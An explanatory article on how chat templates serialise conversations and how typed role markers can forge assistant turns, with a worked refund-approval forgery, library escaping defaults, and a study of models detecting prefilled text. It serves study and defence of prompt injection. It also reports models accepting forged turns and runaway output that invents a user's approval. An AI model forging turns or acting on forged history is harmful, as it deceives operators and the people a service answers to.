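# Role impersonation in chat prompts: how conversation history becomes text, and how an assistant turn can be forged

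## How a chat model receives a conversation

Role impersonation in chat prompts means giving a language model text under a label that gives the wrong author. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model trained to answer in dialogue. Each message is a turn, and every turn has a role, usually one of three: system (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), user, or assistant (the model's replies). A forged assistant turn is text that someone else wrote, presented to the model as its own earlier output in order to mislead it. The difficulty of forging a turn depends on how the software around the model converts the conversation into input.

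### One sequence, sent again on every call

A language model's only operation is to take a sequence of tokens and assign each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of fifty tokens takes fifty runs. In symbols, the model computes $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. This probability depends only on the tokens to the right of the bar and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that do not change during a conversation.

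According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the formatting guide for a widely used open-source library, chat-trained models still continue a sequence of tokens, as other language models do. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system instructions, user messages, tool results and the model's own past replies therefore all sit in a single string. The model receives no other record of the conversation, so if someone deletes a turn or rewrites an earlier reply, it has only the altered version to work from.

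A chat model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between calls. To get a second reply, an application has to send the first question, the first reply and the new question together. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to Claude as stateless by default and has programmers send the full history with each request, including every earlier response as an assistant message. OpenAI describes its text generation requests as "independent and stateless". This is also convenient for the provider, because any machine with a copy of the weights can answer the next request.

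Both companies can also keep the history on their own servers. OpenAI lets a programmer pass the identifier of a stored conversation, and Anthropic has a beta feature, message threads, that holds a conversation until five minutes after its last request. The model still needs the earlier turns as input, so the server, rather than the programmer, resends them, and OpenAI bills for them again at every step of a chain of responses. In a log that a customer posted on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Tokens usage on Response API with previous message*, the input rose from 148 tokens to 8,373 over nine calls. Each figure after the first equals the previous call's input plus its output plus exactly 148, which supports one reply's suggestion that the customer was sending the same opening text every time.

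The work therefore grows faster than the conversation. In a conversation of ten 200-token turns, alternating between user and assistant, the model replies five times. Ignoring the few tokens of formatting, its input is 200 tokens on the first call, 600 on the second (question, reply, new question), then 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800, for a total of 5,000. The five replies add another 1,000, so the model processes 6,000 tokens for a 2,000-token conversation. In general, $n$ replies take $200n^2$ tokens of input, so doubling the conversation's length quadruples the input.

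Providers avoid most of the repetition by caching. In a transformer, the architecture that nearly all of these models share, the intermediate results at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The software can store those results and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. The model then processes each of the 2,000 tokens roughly once. The cache doesn't record whether the model wrote the earlier replies, because the stored numbers depend only on the tokens. If a programmer had typed a reply that matched the model's version token for token, the cache would hold the same numbers, apart from rounding differences.

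The context window limits how long the sequence can be. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens against it, and for one version of GPT-4o from August 2024 it was 128,000 tokens. Early chat models had much smaller windows. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide to calling GPT-3.5 Turbo, gives a limit of 4,096 tokens and suggests removing the oldest messages when a conversation reaches it. The model then receives no indication that those turns took place.

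### One exchange in three forms

Suppose a shop uses a chat model as its assistant. A customer asks, "Is order 1042 refundable?" The assistant replies, "I need to check that order first." The customer answers, "Please do."

The shop's application stores this as a message list of three records in order, each with a field for the role and a field for the content. The first record has the role "user" and the customer's question, the second has the role "assistant" and the reply, and the third has the role "user" and the customer's go-ahead. The application fills in the role, and no field records where the content came from.

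The model takes a sequence, not a list, so a program called the chat template has to flatten the records, a step known as serialisation. Templates are short. The one Mistral documents for its first tokeniser loops over the messages, raises an error unless user and assistant alternate, wraps each user message in a pair of markers, and puts an end-of-sequence token (the vocabulary's general marker for the end of a text) after assistant messages only. It has no system role, so by default Mistral's software puts the system instructions in front of the first user message.

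The simplest format a template can produce is a plain-prefix transcript, which puts the speaker's name and a colon before each message, as in the script of a play. These prefixes are role markers, the characters or tokens that open a turn and name its role. In this format they are ordinary text that anyone could type. ChatML, which OpenAI introduced with the ChatGPT API, builds its role markers around special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that exist only for structure and that ordinary text should not produce. One special token starts every message and another ends it. Here is the shop's conversation in both formats, at the point where the application requests the assistant's second reply.

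| Piece, in order | Plain-prefix transcript | ChatML | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the customer's first turn | the word USER and a colon | message-start token, the word "user", line break | template |
| The question about order 1042 | ordinary text | ordinary text | customer |
| Close of that turn | a space | message-end token, line break | template |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | the word ASSISTANT and a colon | message-start token, the word "assistant", line break | template |
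| The reply about checking | ordinary text | ordinary text | model on the first call, application on this one |
| Close of the reply | end-of-sequence token | message-end token, line break | model on the first call, template on this one |
| Opening of the customer's second turn | the word USER and a colon | message-start token, the word "user", line break | template |
| The go-ahead | ordinary text | ordinary text | customer |
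| Close of that turn | a space | message-end token, line break | template |
| Empty assistant header | the word ASSISTANT and a colon, with nothing after them | message-start token, the word "assistant", line break, with nothing after them | template |

The model generated the reply about checking on the first call. On the second call, the application sends that reply back as input, and the template places it between markers, just as it does with the customer's words. The application could have sent a different sentence instead, and Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude.

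Formatting takes up much of a short prompt. In a code check from Microsoft's guide, a user turn containing only the word "Hello", followed by an empty assistant header, comes to seven tokens, six of which are structure. The model receives "Hello" (number 9906 in that vocabulary) and the message-start token (number 100264) as entries of the same kind in the same list.

The empty header at the end gets the model to answer. Without it, the most likely next token after "Please do" might well continue the customer's message, and Hugging Face warns that a model can extend the user's text in this way instead of replying. With the header in place, the next token falls at the start of an assistant turn, where training has made assistant-like text probable. Meta's Llama 3 does the same with different tokens. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, one token opens the whole text, a pair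 of tokens brackets each role name, an end-of-turn token closes each message, and the prompt always ends with an assistant header. The older Llama 2 had no such header. As Meta describes them, its markers enclosed the user's messages, and the reply followed the closing marker.

None of these markers means anything before training. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral's own Instruct version and Zephyr, two chat models that use different formats even though developers made them from the same base model. According to its guide, either model performs drastically worse when given the other's markers.

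### How training gives the markers their meaning

A developer first pretrains a base model on a very large body of text, so that it can continue any text. To turn it into a chat model, the developer collects dialogues, formats each one with the chat template, and continues training on the results, which is called fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the template omits the empty assistant header because a finished dialogue has no reply left to generate. The developer can also reuse an existing format. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that copies a chat model's template to another model.

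Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to the token that actually came next. For chat fine-tuning the developer usually counts only part of the sequence:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to the text of an assistant turn, including the token that closes it, and 0 otherwise. This is called loss masking. In the shop's conversation, the words "I need to check that order first" and the closing token after them count towards the loss. The question about order 1042, the customer's go-ahead and all the headers do not. Ye and colleagues describe user and tool text as masked in this way. Masked text still affects training because the model uses it to predict the tokens in the assistant turn, but fine-tuning does not train the model to produce it.

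Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's internal activity on user text might give a cleaner view of what it has understood, since it has no next word to prepare at those positions. They present this as an unstudied idea. One reason for caution is that pretraining scores every token, so a model starts fine-tuning already trained to predict all kinds of text, including customers' questions. Not all fine-tuning masks user text, either. Hugging Face's guide applies the template and then uses the standard training recipe for language models, which scores every token unless the developer specifies masking.

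People wrote many of the assistant turns in such a dataset, and other models wrote many of the rest. During this stage of training, the assistant label therefore marks text that the model being trained did not generate, and the loss pushes the model to treat that text as what it would have written. Later stages often use the model's own output. Fine-tuning on templated dialogues teaches the model what an assistant turn looks like and what tends to follow one, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish its own text from someone else's, which matters a good deal for forgery.

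### Who stops the reply

A model cannot stop by itself, since the software can always request another token, so chat formats use an end-of-turn token to mark where a response ends. The model is trained to predict this token like any other, and learns to make it probable once an answer is complete. During generation, the software compares each new token with a list of stop tokens and halts when it finds a match. Some older formats use the end-of-sequence token to end a turn, while ChatML uses its message-end token. According to the documentation for Forgather, a toolkit for training models, Llama 3 chat models ship with three stop tokens and Qwen 3 with two. When a Claude model finishes normally, Anthropic's interface reports "end_turn" as the reason.

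Two things can go wrong, and they are easy to confuse because the output looks similar. One is that the model never produces the token that ends its answer. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors*, a company troubleshooting guide that reports no measurements, describes a freshly fine-tuned model that answers correctly, starts a new line, invents a user question and answers that as well. The guide attributes this to badly formatted training data, from which the model never learned to stop at the end of an answer. In the shop example, the model would write that it needs to check the order, open a customer turn, write a reply in which the customer says the check isn't needed, and then approve the refund. The model has impersonated its own user, and it uses the invented turn as input for the next token in the same way as a real one.

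The other fault lies in the software. When Meta released Llama 3, the template closed each turn with an end-of-turn token. The chat model correctly produced this token, but the accompanying configuration file did not list it as a reason to stop. *Update generation_config.json*, a correction that a user proposed on Hugging Face, traces the runaway replies to this mismatch and fixes them by changing the file. In *Not stopping after first generation*, Techinix posted a sample of such output. The answer was followed by a second assistant turn that apologised for a mistake and offered a correction, a third that gave thanks for the correction, and a fourth that accepted the thanks and asked for more texts to analyse. The model had written both sides of a conversation under the assistant label. Loss masking may explain some of this behaviour, since fine-tuning scores the end-of-turn token and then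 nothing until the next assistant turn begins, so the model is not trained to predict what comes directly after the token.

Before special tokens were common, software ended the model's turn more crudely, by watching for the other speaker's name. Anthropic's *Completions*, the reference for an older interface, states that its models stop on "Human:" at the start of a new line. If the model began to write the user's next turn, the software cut it off at that label.

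### From typed labels to inserted markers

The system of roles developed without an overall plan. Ye and colleagues begin their history of it with GPT-3, a base model from 2020. Given the question "What is one plus one?", GPT-3 might continue with "What is two plus two?", because a list of sums is a plausible continuation. People found that they could get an answer by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Pretraining text contains a lot of dialogue in this format, so the likely continuation after the second label is a reply. At this point the roles were a prompting technique, and whoever wrote the prompt typed all of them.

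According to Ye and colleagues, ChatGPT in 2022 turned the role labels into tags that software inserts and users can no longer edit. This seems right for people using the ChatGPT website, but programmers could write the tags themselves for longer. OpenAI released the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, as Willison (2023) noted the next day in *A simple Python wrapper for the ChatGPT API*. The announcement, which Keshwani quotes in notes on chat formats, contrasted the unstructured text that earlier GPT models took with the new models' sequence of messages, but added in parentheses that the input was "still rendered to the model as a sequence of" tokens, in ChatML. Programmers who used Microsoft's service could write that ChatML by hand. Microsoft's guide shows a complete prompt as one string, including the special tokens, with code that appends each reply to a list and rebuilds the whole string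 for the next call. In the guide, Microsoft also asks developers to keep their end users from typing those tokens. Microsoft did not retire the model version that accepted such prompts until February 2025.

Anthropic's older interface likewise left the labels to the caller, who typed "Human" and "Assistant" turns into one long prompt. Anthropic's *Legacy API* lists the checks the company ran on the prompt, such as whether it began with a human turn. These checks covered form, so a prompt in which the caller had written both sides of the conversation would pass if the labels were in the right places.

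Developers added new roles as they needed somewhere to put new kinds of text. They introduced a tool role for the results of simple function calls, and agents (models that act through software, for instance by browsing the web) now receive nearly everything from outside through it. Role names can be a little haphazard, as in Llama 4, where the tool role that Meta documents appears in the template as "ipython", the name of a programming environment. Developers then separated reasoning from the reply. Ye and colleagues attribute this split to a conflict in training, because a final answer should be clean and short, while useful reasoning is messy and runs into dead ends, so rewarding concise answers penalizes it. Giving reasoning its own space let developers train it differently from the answer and hide it from the user.

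OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format called harmony, which has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and an order of authority among them for when instructions conflict. The format divides assistant messages into three channels, one for reasoning, one for final answers and one mainly for tool calls. Reasoning is therefore strictly a channel within the assistant role, although Ye and colleagues treat it as a separate role and it functions much like one.

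In harmony, the software also edits the assistant's turns before sending them back to the model. The model ends its final answer with a special token that stops generation, and the software is supposed to replace this with the ordinary end-of-message token when it stores the turn. It should also drop the reasoning once the model has given a final answer; OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives the same rule. Tool use is an exception. If the shop's assistant looks up order 1042 in a database, the reasoning that led to the lookup stays in the sequence so that the model can continue from it. Otherwise, the history sent with the customer's next message includes the sentence about checking the order but not the reasoning behind it. So even in an honest application, the assistant turn in the history is an edited version of what the model generated, and the model has no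 other copy to compare it with.

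## When a typed role marker becomes a real one

A harmony model receives the same tokens for two conversations that differ only in dropped reasoning. The software drops that reasoning on purpose, and this does little harm. A customer who types the characters of a role marker into a message can sometimes also make two different conversations produce the same tokens, but those conversations differ in who said what.

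To pin down when this happens, treat serialisation as a function $s$ that takes a message list and returns a token sequence. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the sequence for a single user message $m$ as

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

Here $\oplus$ joins sequences end to end, $b$ opens a turn, $e$ closes it, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ name the user and the assistant. The last two pieces form the empty assistant header. A longer conversation repeats the first four pieces once per message, with that message's role.

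A collision occurs when $s$ maps two different lists to the same sequence. Forgery inside a message is exact when the application's list collides with one in which the forged sentence is a separate assistant message. The model computes its probabilities from the sequence alone, so they are the same for both lists, however its developer trained it. Jiang and colleagues identify the underlying weakness as the template's fixed format, which the model has to follow but the user doesn't.

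### One message that serialises as three

Take the shop again. In an honest conversation, the customer asks whether order 1042 is refundable ($q$), the assistant replies that it has approved the refund ($f$), and the customer asks for the money today ($g$). Write $U$ for the pieces that open a user turn and $A$ for those that open an assistant turn. The three-message list serialises as

$$U \oplus q \oplus e \oplus A \oplus f \oplus e \oplus U \oplus g \oplus e \oplus A$$

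Now suppose the assistant has said nothing yet, and the customer sends a single message containing the question, the marker that ends a turn, a fake assistant line approving the refund, another end marker and a second user line. If the typed markers become real ones, the result is

$$U \oplus [\,q \oplus e \oplus A \oplus f \oplus e \oplus U \oplus g\,] \oplus e \oplus A$$

The square brackets show where the customer's message starts and ends. They are not in the sequence, and without them the two lines are identical. In ChatML the pieces line up like this:

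| Piece, in order | Source in the three-message conversation | Source in the one-message forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Message-start token, "user", line break | template | template |
| The question about order 1042 | customer | customer |
| Message-end token, line break | template | customer |
| Message-start token, "assistant", line break | template | customer |
| The sentence approving the refund | model on an earlier call, application on this one | customer |
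| Message-end token, line break | template | customer |
| Message-start token, "user", line break | template | customer |
| The request for the money today | customer | customer |
| Message-end token, line break | template | template |
| Message-start token, "assistant", line break | template | template |

The forged text has to end in an unclosed user line because the template always adds its own closing token and assistant header. If the customer stopped after the approval, the template would close the forged assistant turn and immediately open another. The conversation would then have two assistant turns in a row, which Hugging Face says most models don't support. If the customer also typed an end marker after the approval, the template would add a second one, and no ordinary conversation has two in a row. After an unclosed user line, the template's additions appear where they would in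 an ordinary conversation.

Checks on the message list don't catch this, because the list contains only one user message. It passes even Mistral's test that user and assistant messages alternate. The shop's records would also show a single, odd message from the customer, although the model received three turns.

A forger who leaves out even one of ChatML's line breaks produces a different sequence than a real turn would. The model may well respond in the same way, but that depends on its training and is no longer mathematically guaranteed.

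Some collisions don't require a role marker. Mistral's first format puts the shop's instructions at the front of the customer's first message by default. If the shop gave no instructions, a customer could type some at the start of their first message, in the same layout, and the model would receive the same sequence as if the shop had written them.

### Markers made of ordinary characters

Whether the customer can type the template's pieces depends first on what those pieces are made of. In the simplest formats, such as Anthropic's older interface with its typed "Human" and "Assistant" labels, they are ordinary characters. Anyone can type such a label, and the tokeniser (the program that turns text into token numbers) has no separate entry for the official version.

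Mistral's early models may belong here too. Mistral lists control tokens (its name for special tokens) as new in its second tokeniser, which suggests that the first tokeniser's bracketed instruction markers were ordinary text. The plain-prefix transcript is a mixed case, because a forger can type everything in it except the end-of-sequence token after each assistant reply.

Many applications use ordinary characters to add a second layer of structure inside a message. A developer might wrap the customer's words in XML-style tags, which are labels in angle brackets, to separate them from the surrounding instructions. Yeung (2026), in *Inside the Prompt*, an article from the security company HiddenLayer, points out that the tokeniser treats these tags like any other text the user supplies. A customer who learns the tag's name can therefore type a closing tag and then open a new one.

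A developer can't fix this in the tokeniser, because the genuine label and the typed one have the same token numbers by design. The only option left is to delete or rewrite anything in the customer's text that looks like a label, which damages honest messages too. For example, a customer complaining about an earlier chat might paste in the log, which contains "Assistant:".

### Special tokens, parsed or escaped

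Special tokens can help developers distinguish real role markers from typed ones, because each has a number that ordinary text doesn't need. But developers also give each special token a written form so that people can read and edit templates, and a customer can type that form. The tokeniser can either parse the typed characters into the special token or escape them, which means encoding them as ordinary tokens like any other text.

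Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows both with the tokeniser of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Phi-3 has one special token that opens an assistant turn. When Willison passed its written form to the tokeniser as plain text, he got the single number 32001, the real marker's number. With the split_special_tokens option on, the same characters became six ordinary tokens, numbered 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The number 29989 repeats because the marker's spelling contains two vertical bars.

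In the first case, the model cannot tell the typed marker from the template's. In the second, the characters still spell a role marker, but the model receives a token sequence that no template would produce for one.

ChatML falls in between, because only the tokens around the role name are special. In Yeung's GPT-4o example, a real system header takes three tokens: 200264, 17360 (the word "system") and 200266. The last is a separator token, where older ChatML has a line break. When the same header is typed and escaped, it takes thirteen tokens, including 17360. Escaping therefore changes the tokens around the role name but not the token for the name itself. Yeung thinks this overlap helps explain why many models still follow imitation markers.

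If every typed marker is escaped, exact forgery inside a message is impossible, because the number of special tokens then depends only on the number of messages. In ChatML, each message contributes one message-start token and one message-end token, and the empty header at the end adds one more message-start token, so $n$ messages give $2n + 1$ special tokens. The real three-message conversation has seven, while the forged message, once escaped, has three. More generally, if message contents never contain special tokens, a program can split the sequence at those tokens and recover where each message began and ended.

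Software can also delete the marker. Karpathy, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, the post that prompted Willison's note, observed that ChatGPT couldn't repeat the end-of-text marker, and guessed that at best the service was removing it. A year earlier, in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) found that GPT-4 behaved as though the marker weren't there when he typed it. But when he got the model to produce the marker itself, by having it remove the spaces from a spaced-out version, the reply turned to an unrequested discussion of obesity. Carlini suspected that the chat software stopped only at a different token, so the model continued as if a new document had begun.

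In his case, the marker appears in the model's output, which becomes input on the next call. Suppose the shop's assistant writes out the characters of a marker because a customer asked it to. If the tokeniser parses special tokens when the application sends that reply back, those characters become a real marker in an assistant turn that nobody tampered with. Escaping only the user's messages does not prevent this.

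### How the boundary gets lost

Some software escapes typed markers and some doesn't, depending mostly on whether it inserts the real markers before or after it turns text into tokens.

If the template inserts the markers before tokenisation, it writes the whole conversation as one string, which the tokeniser then reads. The tokeniser must turn the template's markers into special tokens for the conversation to work. But the string doesn't record which characters came from the template and which from the customer, so the tokeniser also converts any identical marker the customer typed. Switching on split_special_tokens doesn't help, because it would break up the template's own markers too, and the model would receive a conversation without working role markers.

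The other order keeps the boundary. The software encodes each message's text on its own, with parsing switched off, and then places the special tokens around the results by number:

$$U \oplus T(c_1) \oplus e \oplus A \oplus T(c_2) \oplus e \oplus \dots$$

Here $T$ encodes text as ordinary tokens only, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contents of the first two messages. No spelling of a marker in $c_1$ can produce $e$ or $A$, because $T$ never outputs those numbers. Encoding the messages separately does not prevent the forgery if $T$ still parses special tokens.

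OpenAI knew about the problem when it published ChatML. Its original description, preserved in *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), represents a conversation as a list in which special tokens are labelled objects and everything else is a plain string. The same page also shows the conversation as one long string, but calls that format "unsafe" and warns that user input can inject special tokens into it. Microsoft's early guide nevertheless had programmers build the single string.

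A third approach keeps the string but records where each part of it came from. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware, describes such a system in its template engine documentation. The engine flags text that came from the input and keeps the flag as the template transforms that text. When the template joins several pieces into one or splits one into several, the result counts as input only if every piece did. Plain concatenation keeps the pieces separate, each with its own flag. In the documentation's example, a single user message imitates a system turn and a second user turn. The formatted prompt contains that message as one flagged part between two unflagged ones, so the tokeniser can parse markers in the outer parts and escape them in the middle.

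Keeping the boundary causes some problems. The llama.cpp documentation mentions templates that build a marker by putting the message's role name between two pieces of punctuation. The role name comes from the input, so the engine flags it as input and the genuine marker no longer works as a special token. Some templates also put a space before the message so that the tokeniser can merge it with the first word, but it can't do this when the space and the word are in separate parts. The model then receives a slightly different sequence than it would if the software tokenised the whole string together, which matters if its developer trained it on whole strings.

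### What common libraries do by default

Some common libraries encode the messages first and add the special tokens afterwards, while others use different methods. Yeung describes the first method as though it were how all chat software works.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the tokeniser converts typed markers into real special tokens by default. Willison's Phi-3 example shows this, and Karpathy found the same with Llama 3, where a typed end-of-text marker became the real token (128001). The tokeniser also added a start token (128000) that he hadn't asked for. According to Willison, the option to prevent the conversion was added in version 4.32.0, in August 2023. Karpathy advises turning that option on, turning off the automatic start token, and adding all special tokens in code. He guessed, without measurements, that around half of all code in use had bugs of this kind.

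Both men also suggest the library's chat-template function as an alternative, though Willison says he would like confirmation that it handles typed markers correctly. The documentation suggests that it doesn't. Mistral describes Transformers as converting a request to a string and then to numbers, an order that loses the boundary. Hugging Face says its tokenisers never split special tokens, and recommends registering a template's markers as special for that reason. Together these imply that a marker typed into a message passes through the template as text and then becomes a real token. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates doesn't mention this problem. It calls tokenising inside the template function "usually the safer option", but the danger it describes is a duplicated start token.

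Mistral's own library, mistral-common, goes from the request to numbers without an intermediate string and tokenises each message separately.

OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken, has the strictest default of these. It raises an error if the text contains a string that spells one of its special tokens. According to a comment in the source code, such tokens can be used to trick a model. The programmer can instead choose to encode the marker as a special token or as ordinary text. As ordinary text, GPT-2's end-of-text marker becomes seven tokens instead of the single token 50256. Karpathy recommends a separate function, encode_ordinary, which always encodes markers as ordinary text.

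Raising an error is safe, but a developer still has to choose how to handle the text. A shop whose assistant crashes whenever a customer pastes in a marker will want to fix that quickly, and tiktoken's error message lists the setting that makes the marker real before the instructions for encoding it as normal text.

With the library for OpenAI's harmony format, the programmer builds a conversation out of message objects, and the library renders it directly into tokens, as OpenAI's guide shows, with no need for an ambiguous string in between. This is the right design for keeping typed text separate from real markers, but the interface alone isn't enough to show that the library escapes markers in every field. In OpenAI's example, the programmer types the written form of one special token into a field that describes a tool call's format. If the library turns those characters into the real token,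 as the example seems to require, an application shouldn't copy a customer's text into that field.

In llama.cpp, whether a typed role marker becomes a real one depends on the calling program. The template engine tracks where text came from only if the caller asks it to, and it leaves parsing decisions to later programs, such as llama.cpp's own server. An engine that llama.cpp used earlier offered less protection. In that engine's documentation in *minja.hpp*, ochafik warns that a user can write a message that looks like an assistant response, and lists fixing this among the project's non-goals. He says there is no standard way to escape special tokens and advises programmers to clean up messages before applying a template. However, he expects that a forged tool call in the history should not normally run, because software should look for tool calls only in newly generated tokens.

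In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, the default depends on the model. For templates in Hugging Face's format, Corgea's security advisory *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* implies that the template step returns a string to be tokenised later. For Mistral's tokenisers, the corresponding vLLM function returns token numbers, and programmers should never use the plain encoding function for chat, according to a comment in older vLLM code. For harmony models, vLLM has helper functions built around OpenAI's library. Two models on the same server could therefore treat the same customer message differently.

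GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (May 2026) describes a fault in vLLM triggered by text-only prompts that spelled out the special tokens for an image or a video. vLLM treated the typed text as real tokens, looked for image or video data that didn't exist, and crashed. The fault affected versions from 0.6.1 until it was fixed in 0.20.0. These tokens don't mark roles, so the report shows that vLLM parsed typed text as special tokens, but not that a turn was forged. The fix for the crash also doesn't establish that vLLM now escapes role markers.

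### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Karpathy, Willison and OpenAI's ChatML document all compare typed markers to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the shop's program looks up customers by name, and pastes whatever the customer typed between quotation marks in the middle of a command. A customer who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will read the rest of the text as part of the command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as instructions.

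The comparison with SQL injection works well for serialisation. In both cases, a program combines trusted structure and untrusted text into one string, and a later program reads that string with no record of which part was which. The fix is to keep the two separate. Encoding each message separately and adding special tokens by ID closely resembles using a parameterised query.

The comparison with SQL injection stops working once the tokens reach the model, as David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine has fixed rules about what counts as a command, so a parameter can never become one, whatever it contains. A language model has no such rules. It predicts the next token from everything in its input, and a sentence in a user turn can change that prediction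 as much as a sentence anywhere else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The line contains no role marker, so escaping markers would not stop it.

David C also says that a model makes no distinction at all between data and instructions, which seems a little too strong. With correct escaping, the sequence records which text came in which turn, and training can teach a model to use that record. In its ChatML document, OpenAI hoped that this would "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since the model could tell the developer's instructions from the user's. But a model that can distinguish them won't necessarily act on the distinction. The database always enforces the boundary because its programmers wrote code that does nothing else, whereas how reliably the model follows it depends on its training.

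Even if a shop's chatbot escapes typed role markers perfectly, a customer can still write that the assistant approved a refund an hour ago. The model will receive that claim correctly labelled as part of a user turn, but it may respond as if the claim were true.

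## Whether a model can tell a forged turn from its own

Forging a false claim into an assistant turn gives the forger an advantage over putting it in a user turn, because the model receives the claim as its own earlier statement. The way chat models work prevents a model from detecting this with certainty. It can guess, and several research groups have measured how well models guess.

### What identical input rules out

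The argument that a model cannot detect forgery with certainty has two premises. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on its weights and the token sequence, and a forged history can match a genuine one token for token. When the histories match, the model's possible replies have the same probabilities after either one, including its replies to "Did you write that?" A model that correctly says it wrote a genuine sentence will therefore wrongly say it wrote an identical forged one just as often.

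The cache doesn't help a model tell a forged turn from its own, because the model's intermediate results, called activations, are the same for a typed reply as for an identical generated one. Rounding errors can differ slightly, but they also vary with the hardware, so they would be an unreliable way to detect a forgery.

The activations do, however, contain a prediction of each word in a reply, computed from the text before it. The model computes these predictions for a forged reply too, as it processes the text, so each word can be compared with its prediction.

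If a forged conversation has the same words in the same turns as a genuine one, the model receives identical input. Even when the words differ, the chat formats described so far have no provenance signal, meaning no record of where a turn really came from. A role marker gives only the role that the software assigned, even if the model would never produce the words under it. The model may still be able to guess that a turn is forged, because the words themselves are evidence about who wrote them.

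How strong that evidence is depends on two probabilities. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model would write reply $y$ at that point in the conversation, and $q(y)$ the probability that a forger would. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{forged} \mid y)}{P(\text{genuine} \mid y)} = \frac{P(\text{forged})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

If forgers wrote 1 in 100 assistant turns, and a forger were 20 times as likely as the model to write a certain sentence, the odds that the sentence was forged would be 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A model is well placed to estimate $p(y)$, its own probability of writing the sentence, because it is trained to predict text. It has much less evidence about $q(y)$, the forger's probability of writing it, or about how common forgery is, unless the prompt contains a hint.

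### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of guessing directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Strictly, a prefill is text placed at the start of the assistant's reply for the model to continue, but Wang and colleagues use the word for any inserted assistant text. They define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell such text from its own past output.

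The test required harmless text that a model wouldn't write, because a model that backs away from a harmful sentence may be refusing its content rather than recognizing that someone else wrote it. The researchers had GPT-5 write everyday questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, and kept 1,527 of them. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and used it with that model only if it chose the same option all seven times. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions passed.

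The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model had rejected. They put it in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final answer. In the main comparison, the tested model had written this text itself in a separate session, where it had been told to defend that option.

They scored detection by asking the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its previous content. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They scored resistance by checking whether the model's final answer moved away from the inserted position.

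Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of its answer and 9% of the forged earlier turns. It never flagged text it had written itself. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. When they dropped the phrase "prefill attack" from the question, accuracy fell in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but in conversations with a genuine earlier turn, it also raised the share in which the model moved away from its own answer from 1% to 12%. Bayes' rule would predict both increases, since a warning raises the estimate of how common forgery is, and a higher estimate produces more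 true and false alarms.

The 95% figure probably overstates the model's ability to detect forgeries. Wang and colleagues couldn't write into Opus 4.5's real reasoning, so they opened a visible thinking tag in its ordinary reply, and Opus 4.5 rarely produces that tag for a casual question. Of its explanations for flagging these insertions, 97% mentioned odd structure, mostly the tag. Those explanations may not give the true cause of its verdicts, but the model would probably be less likely to notice a forgery without the tag.

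### Forged earlier turns

Forging a complete earlier turn was also the hardest kind of tampering for Opus 4.5 to detect. It flagged the forgery in 9% of these trials, going along with it anyway in 4% and returning to its usual preference in the other 5% or so. In another 28% it returned to its usual preference without flagging anything, which leaves about 63% in which it went along with the forgery without flagging it.

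Here too, Opus 4.5 did better when the question gave it room to reason or described the attack in detail, with a balanced accuracy between 69% and 72% on earlier turns. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of forged turns that a model flags and the share of genuine turns that it accepts, so random guessing scores 50%. If Opus 4.5 accepted every genuine turn, its score would mean that it flagged about four in ten forged turns.

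Even when Opus 4.5 resisted a forged turn, it could still treat that turn as its own. It had consistently preferred a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn, and the forged turn praised the lawn. Asked for a final answer, it returned to the wildflowers and said of the forged turn, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued."

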